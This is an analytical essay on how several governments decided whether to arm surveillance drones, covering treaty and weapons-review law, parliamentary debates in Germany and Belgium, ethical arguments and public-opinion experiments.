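Putting missiles on the Predator raised a legal question that buying it had not. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban covered those that deliver weapons. A Predator takes off from the ground,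 has no pilot aboard, flies on wings and can fly that far. The unarmed Predator was outside the ban because it delivered no weapon, a reason that would no longer apply once it carried two Hellfire missiles.

American government lawyers decided around the end of 2000 that the treaty still allowed an armed Predator. They reasoned that the Predator was not a cruise missile, because it releases its weapons and returns to land instead of carrying a warhead one way to the target. The test launches went ahead early in 2001. Russia never accepted this reading and listed armed American drones among its complaints about the treaty until the treaty ended in 2019. The lawyers' distinction is sensible, but it was not obvious from the treaty's wording.

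*Precision-Strike RPAS* (Fraser, 2019), a Canadian officer's account of the history, describes the technical development as quite smooth and the National Security Council's argument over deployment and legal use as intense. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, CIA director George Tenet wanted to know what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether American leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing it. None of these questions had come up when the aircraft carried only cameras. Officials were still discussing them in the first week of September 2001. The attacks of 11 September and Congress's authorisation of military force a week later ended most of the discussion.

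The United States therefore made its decision almost entirely inside the executive branch, largely in secret, and under great time pressure at the end. The Dutch decision took more than a decade and was made in public. Both governments still had to answer questions at the arming stage they had not needed to answer before.

### France, Canada and Britain

In a speech on 5 September 2017, the French defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would arm the six Reapers it had bought unarmed, most of which were flying over the Sahel. She gave no date and did not name the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *France to arm military surveillance drones* (2017). She argued, much as the Dutch later did, that an aircraft that already watches for many hours could also strike at the right moment. She promised that the drones would not become "killer robots" and that strict national and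 international rules would govern every strike.

The order of events was almost the reverse of the Dutch one. Parly committed France to the principle before the choice of weapon, the integration work and the schedule were settled. A report by French senators earlier that year had prepared the ground, but parliament did not vote separately on arming, whereas in Germany a parliamentary committee had to approve the purchase of missiles for the Heron TP drone. French crews carried out their first strike in December 2019, a little over two years after the speech.

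Canada combined the decision to arm drones with the decision to buy them. Its drone project began in 2000 as a search for a surveillance aircraft and stalled for more than a decade over money, unclear requirements and disputed management. The defence policy of June 2017 revived the project and added precision strike to the requirement, before the government had chosen an aircraft. Fraser calls this the first time a Canadian government formally endorsed such a capability, although on paper it looked like a minor addition to an existing project. In December 2023 Canada announced that it would buy 11 MQ-9Bs, with weapons, for about C$2.5 billion.

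This approach lets parliament and the public judge the armed system as a whole and see its price. But a member who supports surveillance and opposes strikes has to accept or reject both together, whereas a Dutch member could vote for surveillance and decide on strikes later. Fraser, who favours arming, thought the government would have to defend the choice publicly in any case, with a transparent policy and a robust system of accountability. He argued that Canadian forces would face the same legal scrutiny as their allies even if they never took part in covert killings outside a war zone.

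Britain considered arming a smaller drone, the Watchkeeper, but never did. Thales made the army surveillance aircraft, basing it on an Israeli design. Baroness Taylor, a defence minister from 2007 to 2010, confirmed that her ministry was studying what a Watchkeeper with a lightweight weapon could contribute. According to Defence IQ's *UK Considers Arming Watchkeeper*, this was the first time the ministry had acknowledged the possibility. The aircraft then entered service years late and flew briefly in Afghanistan in 2014. In November 2024 the government announced that it would retire the fleet.

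The Watchkeeper case shows that a ministry can study arming a drone, with a manufacturer ready to help, and still let the idea drop. It does not prove that Britain had ethical doubts about arming. The Royal Air Force had been flying armed Reapers since 2008, so the army's smaller drone had little to add as a weapons carrier.

### The legal weapons review

A government that has decided to arm a drone still has several checks to pass. One is a legal review of the weapon, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a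 force can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. The Netherlands, France, Italy, Canada and Britain have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon's own rules require a similar review.

It is less clear whether an existing bomb counts as "new" when it is fitted to a different aircraft. The argument against a fresh review is that the bomb has not changed. The GBU-12, the 500-pound laser-guided bomb that the Dutch chose, has the same warhead and follows the same laser light whether it falls from a jet or a Reaper, so the change of aircraft would not make its fragments unlawful if they were lawful before.

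The argument for a review is that Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again when a modification alters its function, and to assess a weapon together with the way they expect to use it. A Reaper crew aims through a camera and a satellite link with a delay of up to a second in each direction. This could affect how well the crew keeps the laser on a moving vehicle, or how quickly it can steer the bomb away when a child walks into view, even though the bomb's warhead is unchanged.

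A short supplementary review is the most reasonable answer. Lawyers can rely on the earlier findings about the munition and examine only what the new aircraft changes, such as the sensor picture, the delay and the weapons software. A laser-guided bomb on a Reaper would very probably pass, because American and British crews have used that combination for so long. A new seeker that selects targets by itself would need a full review, even if it fitted the same pylon.

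States usually do not review an unarmed surveillance drone under Article 36 when they buy it, because it is not a weapon. This is less certain if the drone carries a laser designator. If "means of warfare" includes equipment that forms part of an attack, a state could be required to review a drone that only marks targets. Most public discussion of Article 36 skips this case because it starts with the missile.

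The Dutch papers do not show whether a review took place. The officials who prepared the 2023 decision consulted the ministry's legal department and wrote in their memo that there were no legal considerations. They may have meant that existing reviews covered the three munitions, or only that the letter to parliament raised no legal problem. States rarely publish weapons reviews, so outsiders can seldom check whether one was done.

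### The supplier's consent

A country that buys American drones needs American agreement twice, first to buy the aircraft and then to arm them. The United States sells the Reaper only from government to government, so the Dutch could not negotiate the purchase with General Atomics alone. When the ministry began to study weapons in 2020, it went back to the American authorities for information, and it then planned to buy the munitions through the same government sales programme. If the United States had refused then, the Netherlands would have had no practical way to arm its surveillance aircraft, because integrating another country's missile on a Reaper also requires cooperation from the manufacturer and the American government.

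Italy's case shows that the supplier's consent can take years and that the buyer may still be slow to use it. The Dutch minister told parliament in January 2014 that Italy already intended to arm its Reapers. The U.S. State Department approved a possible sale of Hellfires, guided bombs and related equipment, worth about $130 million, in November 2015. Yet Italy's defence plans did not include money for arming the aircraft until 2021, when they set aside $69 million over seven years, according to C4ISRNET. Between those dates, the Associated Press's report on France mistakenly named Italy as one of the countries already using armed drones. That mistake is easy to make when a country has the aircraft, the intention to arm it and the supplier's permission, but not the weapon in service.

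Requiring the supplier's consent works as a check only if the supplier has doubts. Washington has few reasons to refuse a NATO ally the same missiles that the ally already fires from helicopters. A buyer outside the alliance may be able to get only the unarmed version, even if its government later wants to arm it.

### Certification and training

The Netherlands avoided much of the technical work by choosing a bomb that French Reapers already carried and the same version of the flight software. It therefore had no development costs for that software, according to the memo of May 2023. The Dutch military still had to apply its own airworthiness rules. In 2018 the ministry had warned that it did not yet have enough information to say whether even the unarmed Reaper met them all.

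Britain took a slower route with the Protector, its version of the newer MQ-9B. It wanted the aircraft to carry two British weapons that had never been fitted to it, the Paveway IV bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons* (2026) reports that the tests ended on 18 June 2026, after six years of work by the two governments and their companies. The Royal Air Force had nearly two decades of experience with armed drones by then, but such experience evidently does not remove the need for engineering work when a force chooses both the aircraft and the weapons.

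Training for armed missions involves people who had no part in the surveillance mission. The Dutch ministry's plan covers instruction, storage, assembly and transport of the weapons, and sets aside some of the munitions for practice. Armourers have to assemble a bomb from its body, fuze and guidance kit and load it safely. Pilots and sensor operators who have learned to keep a camera on a building must also learn when they may attack it. The extra running cost of €0.5 million a year suggests that the ministry expects to do this mostly with its existing squadron.

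### Does buying the aircraft settle the matter?

Schouw worried that salami tactics would make the second decision, on arming, a formality. Much of the Dutch record supports him. The ministry asked in 2011 for an aircraft that could take weapons, kept that condition in later papers and, whenever members asked, told them that arming was not at issue. The aircraft has a planned life of 20 years, so each new government in that time can reconsider whether to arm it. A state that already owns the airframes, ground stations and satellite links also has to pay only for the remaining parts to have an armed drone.

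Some members expected this outcome. Raymond de Roon of the PVV, a right-wing populist party, reminded the committee in 2014 that the pilots of early reconnaissance aircraft had soon carried revolvers and then machine guns, and said he would not be surprised if the Reaper went the same way. He later wrote the motion that asked the government to start arming it.

But the 2011 condition probably made little difference. The ministry's market survey found no other aircraft that met its requirements, and the Reaper could carry weapons whether or not the Dutch asked for it. A government that wants a large, long-endurance surveillance drone will usually end up with a type that another air force flies armed. If buying such an aircraft led automatically to arming it, almost every buyer would have done so by now.

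Several countries have bought unmanned aircraft without arming them. Britain studied weapons for the Watchkeeper but retired it unarmed. Spain helped develop the Reaper's weapons software, but by the summer of 2023 it had not confirmed any plan to arm its own Reapers, despite years of speculation. Belgium took delivery of an aircraft that is ready for weapons and chose to fly it without them. Spain and Belgium may still decide to arm theirs. These cases show that buying an aircraft does not automatically lead to arming it, but they are too few to show how often it does.

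Vuijk's forecast was also right in its main points. The government did need a new requirement, a large budget and a proposal to the House, and the process took nine years, not the three or four that Schouw had feared. Members had time to organise a majority against arming, but they organised one in favour.

The purchase made a later decision to arm cheaper and more likely, but did not settle it. The weakness in the Dutch process was how little members knew when they gave their support. In the motion of April 2022 the House backed arming on condition that the ministry saw a military need, which left the ministry to judge its own case. The cost estimate arrived 13 months later. In January 2014 the minister had said that nobody had asked for a price. If members had insisted on one then, they could have compared an armed fleet with an unarmed one before the Netherlands bought either.

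## Why arming is treated as a threshold

In Germany and Belgium, military leaders spent years asking to arm drones that could already carry missiles, and governing parties refused. Germany agreed in 2022 and Belgium in 2025. Their parliamentary papers record the arguments in unusual detail, along with the names of several politicians who changed their minds.

### Germany, 2014–2022

The German debate began in 2014 with a public hearing of the Bundestag's defence committee on legal and ethical questions. At first only the Greens and the Left opposed arming, according to *Heron TP in Israel* (2022). The plans came from a coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD).

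The same parties formed another government in March 2018 and agreed to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli surveillance drone able to carry missiles, until a European drone was ready. Their coalition agreement said that the Bundestag would decide on weapons separately after a detailed legal and ethical assessment, as quoted in a motion against arming by the Left party (Die Linke, 2020). The June 2018 lease covered only unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*. A binding budget resolution also blocked weapons until the Bundestag lifted it.

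The defence ministry had nevertheless chosen the Heron TP, which Bundestag members approved for unarmed flights in 2018, largely because it could carry a weapon with a small explosive effect. The ministry acknowledged this in its *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020).

The ministry reopened the question in May 2020 with several weeks of public events, live streams and online chats, and sent its report to parliament on 3 July. It argued mainly that armed drones would protect German troops. In one example, from Kunduz in Afghanistan, an unarmed Heron 1 filmed Taliban fighters setting up a rocket position on 31 August 2019. They fired eight rockets at the German camp, and four landed inside it. Nobody was injured, because the drone's pictures had given the troops some warning. The ministry argued that an armed drone could have attacked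 the launchers at once. Drone crews described sitting in their container "condemned to watch" while comrades came under fire.

The Kunduz case supports the ministry's argument less clearly than the ministry suggested. The warning was enough to prevent injuries that day, and an armed drone would have done better only if an officer could have approved a strike before the first launch. The ministry did not say how many minutes the officer would have had to decide.

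The report ended with 15 principles for the use of armed drones. SWP (2020), a foreign-policy institute in Berlin, noted that these took up demands from the SPD. For a few months the approach seemed to work. *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), by Forum DL21, a group on the SPD's left that opposed arming, records that the party's specialists signalled agreement after an expert hearing on 5 October. Then the SPD's regional associations in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg came out against arming, as did its organisation for older members.

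In December 2020 the SPD refused to support arming the Heron TP drone. Its co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and killing by joystick was extremely thin. The party's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned in protest. The FDP (2020), a liberal party then in opposition, had wanted the government to arm the drone quickly and report on its progress by the end of January 2021. Instead the plan went "on ice", according to AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022).

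The debate seems to have persuaded few people. Franke and Scheidt (2020) wrote that after ten years nobody was adding new arguments, and that the political camps and civil society groups had hardly changed their positions. *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), a motion against arming, conceded that both sides had stated their views but doubted that they had moved closer to agreement.

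A change of government ended the deadlock. In November 2021 the SPD, the Greens and the FDP presented a coalition agreement that promised to make arming possible under binding and transparent conditions. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine three months later probably hastened a decision that the parties had already made in principle. On 6 April 2022 the Bundestag's defence and budget committees approved 140 missiles for five leased Heron TPs, 60 for training and 80 for operations. The cost was €152.6 million, including training and maintenance. The government kept the type of missile secret, and the defence committee met behind closed doors.

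Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* describes a draft resolution, seen by the news agency, that allowed combat use only with parliament's explicit approval. Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* (2022) adds that the coalition linked the drones' use to the protection of soldiers, wanted crews to work in the theatre of operations, and required binding principles that two committees would have to approve.

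The Christian Democrats, now in opposition, welcomed the missiles but attacked the conditions. In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, their chief whip, Frei (2022), called the conditions a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces. He claimed that parliament would take over operational control of the drones and make them unusable in an emergency. The reported terms, however, set limits for a whole mission and give members of parliament no say in individual strikes.

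### Belgium, 2016–2026

Belgium's argument over armed drones began with the choice of aircraft. In June 2016 the defence minister, Steven Vandeput of the Flemish nationalist N-VA, planned to buy long-endurance drones for intelligence and left a later government free to arm them. Two years later his ministry offered parliament's procurement committee a single candidate, the MQ-9B SkyGuardian. *L'armement des drones belges* (Bannenberg and Longuet, 2022), a history and critique from the Brussels peace research institute GRIP, records the complaints that followed. Benoît Hellings, a Green, called the SkyGuardian the most expensive, heaviest, least European and "most armable" option. Georges Dallemagne, a centrist, objected that considering only attack drones had almost forced the choice. Belgium completed the €226 million purchase of four aircraft and two ground stations in August 2020.

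Parliament had meanwhile confused matters with a resolution in July 2018. Its title referred to a ban on "killer robots and armed drones", but its text covered only those that were fully automated, and the SkyGuardian is not. Some of the press reported that Belgium had given up on arming its drones. The resolution's sponsor, Peter Buysrogge of the N-VA, later accused his opponents of mistaking armed drones for killer robots, but Bannenberg and Longuet point out that he had introduced that confusion himself.

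The next government decided against arming the aircraft. An expert panel recommended weapons in June 2021, but the defence minister, Ludivine Dedonder of the French-speaking Socialists (PS), did not follow its advice. Her 2022 strategic plan repeated the 2016 passage on drones almost word for word but left out the sentence on arming.

Buysrogge then asked parliament to overrule her. The Defence Staff supported him in a 12-page opinion, but the defence committee rejected his resolution by 10 votes to 4 on 26 October 2022. The committee's report, *Proposition de résolution relative à l'élargissement des capacités de la Défense* (Defossé, 2022), shows that the majority had different reasons. The Greens objected on ethical grounds and cited the civilians killed by American drones. Vooruit, the Flemish Social Democrats, wanted a clear legal framework and saw no obvious benefit for Belgium's current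 operations. Denis Ducarme of the French-speaking liberals (MR) thought the proposal premature because the war in Ukraine would teach armies a great deal about drones. Dallemagne, a non-voting member of the committee who had criticised the purchase, now spoke for arming.

On 22 January 2025 the same committee backed a new version by 11 votes to 1, with three abstentions. *Proposition de résolution visant à armer les capacités UAS de la Défense* (Ponthier, 2025), another committee report, records the debate. Axel Weydts of Vooruit said his party's view had changed profoundly with the geopolitical situation, and that it would be irresponsible to lag behind partners and enemies. Ducarme now warned that Belgium might become isolated. Only the far-left Workers' Party voted against. The Greens and the PS abstained, though the Green member, Staf Aerts, said he could consider arming under very strict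 ethical conditions.

The geopolitical explanation is incomplete, because Russia had invaded Ukraine eight months before the committee said no. Two more years of war may well have changed some minds, but coalition loyalty probably explains part of both results. Vooruit, the MR and the Flemish Christian Democrats had belonged to the government whose plan excluded weapons, and within days of the 2025 vote they joined a new government under Bart De Wever of the N-VA.

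The adopted text, the Chambre des représentants' *Proposition de résolution visant à armer les capacités UAS de la Défense* (2025), asks the government to arm the SkyGuardians without delay, keep people responsible for decisions, and break the "taboo" on armed drones within the armed forces. Kjell Vander Elst, a Flemish liberal, objected that the military had never had such a taboo and that the reluctance was purely political. Buysrogge replied that the taboo had existed at the defence ministry, under political pressure.

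The government still moved slowly. In August 2025 it repeated that the drones would only gather intelligence for the time being, according to Belga's *Belgium moves ahead with plans to arm its SkyGuardian drones*. Later that year parliament's procurement committee approved the tender for weapons, and the cabinet approved it on 12 December. The official announcement, SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Marchés publics pour la Défense* (2025), lists the arming of the SkyGuardian as one of eight purchases, which also include munitions trolleys, buggies and quad bikes.

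Belgium chose the British-developed Brimstone missile first and the American Hellfire second. The Brussels Times' *Belgium buys €700 million worth of missiles* put the Brimstone order at €10 million and a forthcoming Hellfire order at about €25 million. Washington had approved a larger sale of up to 240 Hellfires for as much as $79 million, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Belgium to arm its MQ-9B SkyGuardian remotely piloted aircraft*. In July 2026 the defence minister, Theo Francken, announced the Brimstones would be on the aircraft within months, because Belgium could rely on British test results. Janes lists the GBU-54 guided bomb as the weapon to follow.

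### Weapon, pilot or political occasion

The German and Belgian debates mixed objections to the weapon, to the absence of a pilot on board, and to the way governments made the decision. Two hypothetical cases help separate them. In one, a state fits missiles to a crewed helicopter that it has always flown unarmed. In the other, a state buys a drone that is armed from the start.

| Argument | Mainly about | Helicopter armed later | Drone bought armed |
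|---|---|---|---|
| Arming turns an observer into a killer | The weapon | Applies | Does not apply |
| Killing without risk to oneself is morally different | The missing pilot | Does not apply | Applies |
| A separate vote keeps parliament in charge | The political occasion | Applies if parliament had approved an unarmed aircraft | Does not apply, since the purchase includes the weapons |
| An armed drone differs from an F-16 only in where the pilot sits (an argument against a threshold) | The missing pilot | Does not apply | Applies |

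Opponents in both countries also predicted that armed drones would make force easier to use, and German critics asked whether such drones were a step towards autonomous weapons. Both concerns are about what happens after arming, and people can accept or reject them whatever they think of the arguments in the table.

### From observer to killer

According to this argument, the crew of an unarmed drone gathers information, and other people decide what to do with it. Once the aircraft carries missiles, the same crew can kill the people it has been watching. Giving someone the power to kill is a serious moral step, so a state should take it openly and deliberately rather than treat it as an equipment upgrade.

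Critics reply that the observer already takes part in killing. Besides marking targets with a laser, the crew of an unarmed drone can contribute to a strike by describing what it sees. Bannenberg and Longuet give two examples in which other aircraft carried out the attack. In Afghanistan in February 2010, an American drone crew repeatedly interpreted what it saw as evidence that a group of travellers were insurgents. Helicopters attacked on the basis of those reports and killed between 15 and 23 civilians, including children. In Mali in January 2021, a French drone crew watched a group of men for several hours before jets bombed them, killing 22. UN investigators concluded that 19 of the dead were civilians, which France denies.

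Belgium's 2022 plan shows the same difficulty. The SkyGuardian would carry no weapons but would help select targets. A Belgian crew could therefore have helped kill people with an ally's bomb under a policy that many members supported on ethical grounds. Belgian troops in danger might also have called on an ally's drone. Jasper Pillen, a Flemish liberal, complained in February 2022 that they would have to rely on armed French drones for close support if Belgian and French troops served in the same place.

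Arming an unmanned aircraft still changes its crew's part in a strike. The crew now fires the weapon itself, and nobody has to call in a second aircraft whose crew might ask questions. But both examples suggest that the second crew is a weak safeguard if it depends on the first for its understanding of the scene.

Arming can also change how an aircraft is used. According to Bannenberg and Longuet, a US Army study group found that commanders in the 2016–2017 battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul too often diverted aircraft that could both watch and strike, particularly armed drones, from observation to bombing. This left fewer aircraft to look for civilians. A state that arms a small surveillance fleet could face the same problem, and Belgium has ordered only six aircraft.

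Supporters of arming also believe that it changes the crew's role, and they welcome the change. The German crews who felt condemned to watch wanted to be able to intervene. When Belgium announced that it would arm its drones, Belgian Wings' *Belgian MQ-9B Drones to be armed with European Brimstone Missiles* (2026) carried a report describing a "major transformation" of aircraft Belgium had bought for reconnaissance.

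The argument is right that missiles give the crew a new power, but the crew's responsibility begins before the drone carries them. If taking part in killing requires a deliberate decision, parliament should make that decision when the drone first helps to select or mark targets. Neither the German condition of 2018 nor the Belgian vote of 2022 was about that step.

### Killing without risk

Christian Enemark's *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013) makes a well-known case against killing at no risk to oneself. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing personally to deserve it, and one traditional explanation is that each side exposes itself to danger from the other. A drone crew far from the fighting is in no danger from the people it attacks. Enemark argued that without mutual risk, it is harder to distinguish war morally from other violence, or to see the person who fires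 as a soldier whose profession demands courage.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser had defended nearly the opposite view in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argues that commanders who give someone a justified task have a duty not to expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve something that safer means cannot. Armies already accept this when they send a robot to defuse a bomb. If a drone can carry out a justified strike as well as a crewed jet, sending the jet endangers the pilot for nothing. On this view, soldiers do not owe their enemies a fair fight, especially if the enemy's cause is unjust.

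The mutual-risk argument also counts against weapons that almost everyone accepts. In answers to questions from the public, the BMVg pointed out that artillery and combat-aircraft crews are also removed from the fighting. A jet pilot high above an enemy without modern air defences is in little danger from the people below. Enemark's defenders can answer that the pilot may still crash and be captured, which can't happen to a drone crew in another country. But that is a small difference to support a moral boundary between the two weapons.

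Germany tried to bring its drone pilots closer to the fighting by stationing them in the area of operations. The ministry said this kept them close to the troops they supported. It may make pilots less detached, but it hardly creates mutual risk. Rockets may endanger a pilot in a guarded camp, as the attack at Kunduz showed, but the person the pilot is watching on the screen usually poses no danger to them.

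Walter-Borjans's remark about the joystick was about this detachment. Franke (2021) called the popular picture of crews as computer gamers in air-conditioned offices unfair, because several people share the work of flying, analysing data and handling weapons. The evidence on crews' mental health also counts against this picture. According to the ministry's report, drone crews suffer from depression, addiction, exhaustion and "moral injury", although post-traumatic stress disorder is rarer among them than among pilots in the theatre of operations. Such distress may be an argument against arming, as Defossé argued for the Greens in the Belgian committee, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that crews kill casually because they feel nothing.

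Strawser's argument holds only if the strike is justified and the drone does not shift the danger to bystanders. German critics disputed the second condition, arguing that reducing the risk to soldiers is wrong if it increases the risk to people who have no part in the fighting. The ministry replied that long observation and small warheads could reduce the danger to civilians. Whether they do depends on the mission and the weapon.

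In the German debate, the soldiers at risk were mostly on the ground, in camps and convoys. Some members of the armed forces who had been deployed argued that the debate gave too little weight to the state's duty of care towards its troops. The lawyer Stefan Talmon had gone further in a 2014 newspaper article, "Die Pflicht zur Drohne" (roughly, "The duty to have drones"). In a statement to the Bundestag, the Max-Planck-Institut answered that the duty to protect soldiers does not require the state to buy any particular equipment, and that an armed drone is a weapon, not passive protection. This distinction is sound because a missile that protects a convoy may also kill a passer-by, whereas a helmet endangers nobody else, so its wearer's safety is nearly all that matters.

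Concern for soldiers is a strong reason to arm drones, but it does not outweigh every other consideration. The argument against riskless killing is weaker. Even if it succeeded, it would give no reason to treat arming a drone later differently from buying one already armed, because the crew is equally safe in both cases.

### Who gets to decide

Parliaments have another reason to insist on a separate decision, which is that they often approve a drone because the government says it is for surveillance. Arming the drone later gives the government a power that the earlier vote did not cover, and a democratic state should not acquire a new means of killing without its parliament's consent. Christophe Lacroix of the PS made a version of this argument in the Belgian committee in 2025, saying that the military staff's opinion was not enough for such a choice and that members first needed a thorough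 debate.

The German ministry replied that the Bundestag already had control. The constitution requires the Bundestag's approval before Germany sends armed forces on an operation abroad, and each mandate sets the task, the area and the capabilities the forces may use. On this view, a vote on the missiles themselves adds little, because no German drone could fire one abroad unless members had first voted for the mission.

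This answer is good but incomplete in Germany. The Bundestag can accept or reject a mandate but not amend it, so a member who supports a mission to protect civilians but opposes armed drones has to vote on both together. The resolution of April 2022 reduced the problem by requiring parliament's explicit approval for combat use, so a government could not rely on general wording about aircraft.

In Belgium the reply does not work, because the government can send forces abroad without a prior vote in parliament. Belgian members therefore had more reason than their German colleagues to attach conditions when they agreed to arm drones, yet they attached fewer. Aerts proposed an amendment under which the armed forces would record every use of an armed drone for the defence committee to evaluate, but the committee rejected it by 11 votes to 4. In the resolution it adopted, the committee only asked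 the government for a doctrine on the use of armed drones and for respect for humanitarian law, which gives members no regular way to check what crews do.

The timing of a separate vote also affects how much control it gives parliament. The German ministry planned to integrate and certify the missile on the Heron TP before the Bundestag's decision. Only after a favourable vote would it buy missiles for operations and train crews, which it expected to take at least a year for a first capability and two for a full one. Parliament would therefore have voted after integration, the hardest step to undo. Members who want a real choice should ask for a vote before integration begins.

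This is the most convincing argument for a threshold because it depends on a promise that governments made. It justifies holding a vote on arming, but it is not a reason to vote either way. Someone who strongly favours armed drones can accept it completely, as Ronald Vuijk did in the Dutch debate when he said the government would have to bring arming back to the House.

### An F-16 with the pilot elsewhere

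The Belgian Defence Staff did not see arming drones as a threshold. In 2022 it told the committee that a SkyGuardian differed from a conventional aircraft only in that "the operator is not on board", according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian Government rejects military's advice on arming drones*. Belgium already trusted F-16 pilots to drop bombs under strict rules of engagement. Armed drones would be subject to the same rules and law, and a person would still decide whether to fire. The staff concluded that a parliament that accepts armed F-16s has no legal or ethical reason to refuse armed drones.

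The legal part of the claim is strong. The German ministry also found that neither international nor constitutional law has special rules for armed drones, and described its approval procedure as almost identical to the one for its Tornado jets over Iraq and Syria. But the staff's remark does not answer people who object to remote killing as such, since their entire objection is that the operator is not on board.

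Dedonder gave a technical reply in November 2022, telling the committee that a drone depends on a radio link, which interference can disrupt. Bannenberg and Longuet, who opposed her critics on most other points, agreed that a link could fail while a crew was guiding a missile, but considered this one more of the possible malfunctions that every pilot has to worry about. The risk is a reason to test the link and to restrict use where an enemy can jam it, but it does not put armed drones in a different moral category.

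The staff's other arguments weaken its claim that nothing else differs. The staff told the committee that a drone flies more slowly than a jet, can release its weapon closer to the target, and has cameras that allow better decisions with more involvement from legal advisers. Buysrogge added that three people operate a SkyGuardian, compared with one pilot in a fighter. If remote operation brings these advantages, where the pilot sits matters in practice, and remote operation may also bring disadvantages.

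The advantage in precision is probably smaller than the staff suggested. Bannenberg and Longuet note that half of laser-guided 227-kilogram bombs already land within about a metre of the aiming point. The bomb contains 87 kilograms of explosive and brings down most buildings within 30 metres, whichever aircraft drops it. A smaller warhead would protect people nearby more than a slower release would. Belgium's choice of Brimstone and Hellfire, which contain far less explosive, partly answers this objection, but the bomb it plans to add later does not.

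A more serious difference is the kind of mission. Belgian supporters wanted armed drones mainly to help troops under fire and to hit targets that might soon disappear, and both require crews and commanders to decide quickly. Bannenberg and Longuet cite a 2008 Human Rights Watch report that found NATO air strikes in Afghanistan harmed many more civilians when they were unplanned, and a RAND study that linked the high civilian toll in the Syrian city of Raqqa partly to the large share of hurried strikes. F-16s carry out these missions too, so the studies do not show that drones are worse. A drone that has been overhead for hours may even give its crew more time to understand the scene. But comparing armed drones with a jet on a carefully planned raid understates the risk to civilians.

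People on the ground may also experience the two aircraft differently, because a jet soon leaves while a drone can circle over a village all day. Kris Verduyckt of Vooruit raised the psychological effect on civilians in 2022, and Steven Creyelman of the far-right Vlaams Belang answered that every weapon system has such an effect. The German ministry saw no legal difference between the two aircraft but accepted a practical one. Its principles require planners to consider the psychological effects of armed drones on civilians, especially given how long and over how large an area they fly.

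The staff was right about the law and about who gives the order, but it said too little about how the aircraft would be used. Its comparison also helps explain why soldiers and politicians so often misunderstood each other. Soldiers saw the armed drone as a familiar weapon, like the F-16s and Tornados they already flew but with the pilot in a safer place, while many members of parliament compared it with the unarmed drone they had agreed to acquire and saw an aircraft that could now kill.

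## Whether armed drones make force easier to use

Opponents of armed drones in Germany and Belgium predicted that a government able to strike without risking a pilot would strike more often. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) says armed drones may lower the political threshold for force because they give the state using them an impression of lower risk. Campaigners tend to be firmer. In TruePublica's *Drones ‘lower threshold of lethal force’ academic study finds*, they argue that public reaction to soldiers' deaths restrains leaders, and that without this restraint a quick strike becomes a much easier choice than slow diplomacy.

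The claim that armed drones make force easier to use is the easiest to test of the reasons for treating arming as a threshold, but it depends on three assumptions. The public has to be more willing to support an attack when it expects fewer deaths among its own forces. Leaders have to act on that support or feel the same way themselves. The extra drone strikes have to be attacks the state would not otherwise have made. If a drone replaces a jet or a commando raid that would have gone ahead anyway, it reduces the risk to the state's forces without making attacks more frequent. Researchers have studied public opinion much more than the behaviour of leaders, and there is very little evidence on whether drone strikes replace other attacks.

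### Fewer casualties and public support

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, ran an experiment that several later studies build on. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. Each story described a drone strike, an air strike by a crewed aircraft or an attack by ground troops, and gave one of four aims: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, or saving a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people, assigned at random, read each of the 12 versions.

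Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drone strikes and the most from ground attacks. They preferred drones to ground troops whatever the aim, and to crewed aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones in the story raised support by about as much as the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip opinion toward war in a closely divided country but would not make an unpopular war popular. TruePublica's headline about this study gets the direction of the result right but doesn't indicate its size.

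Even this small effect may come partly from the wording. The drone story stated that no American personnel would be at risk, while the ground-troops story did not mention danger. Readers may also have drawn conclusions from the choice of weapon, for example that the president sent drones because the place was too dangerous for soldiers. A follow-up study, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), removed that clue by leading readers to believe that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather. Across three experiments, support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

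Europeans reacted much as Americans had in 2015. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) adapted the counterterrorism story for a survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for an attack by paratroopers and 4.00 for a drone strike. Most of the difference came from Poland. In Germany, where the survey took place a month after the Bundestag's committees approved missiles for the Heron TP, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

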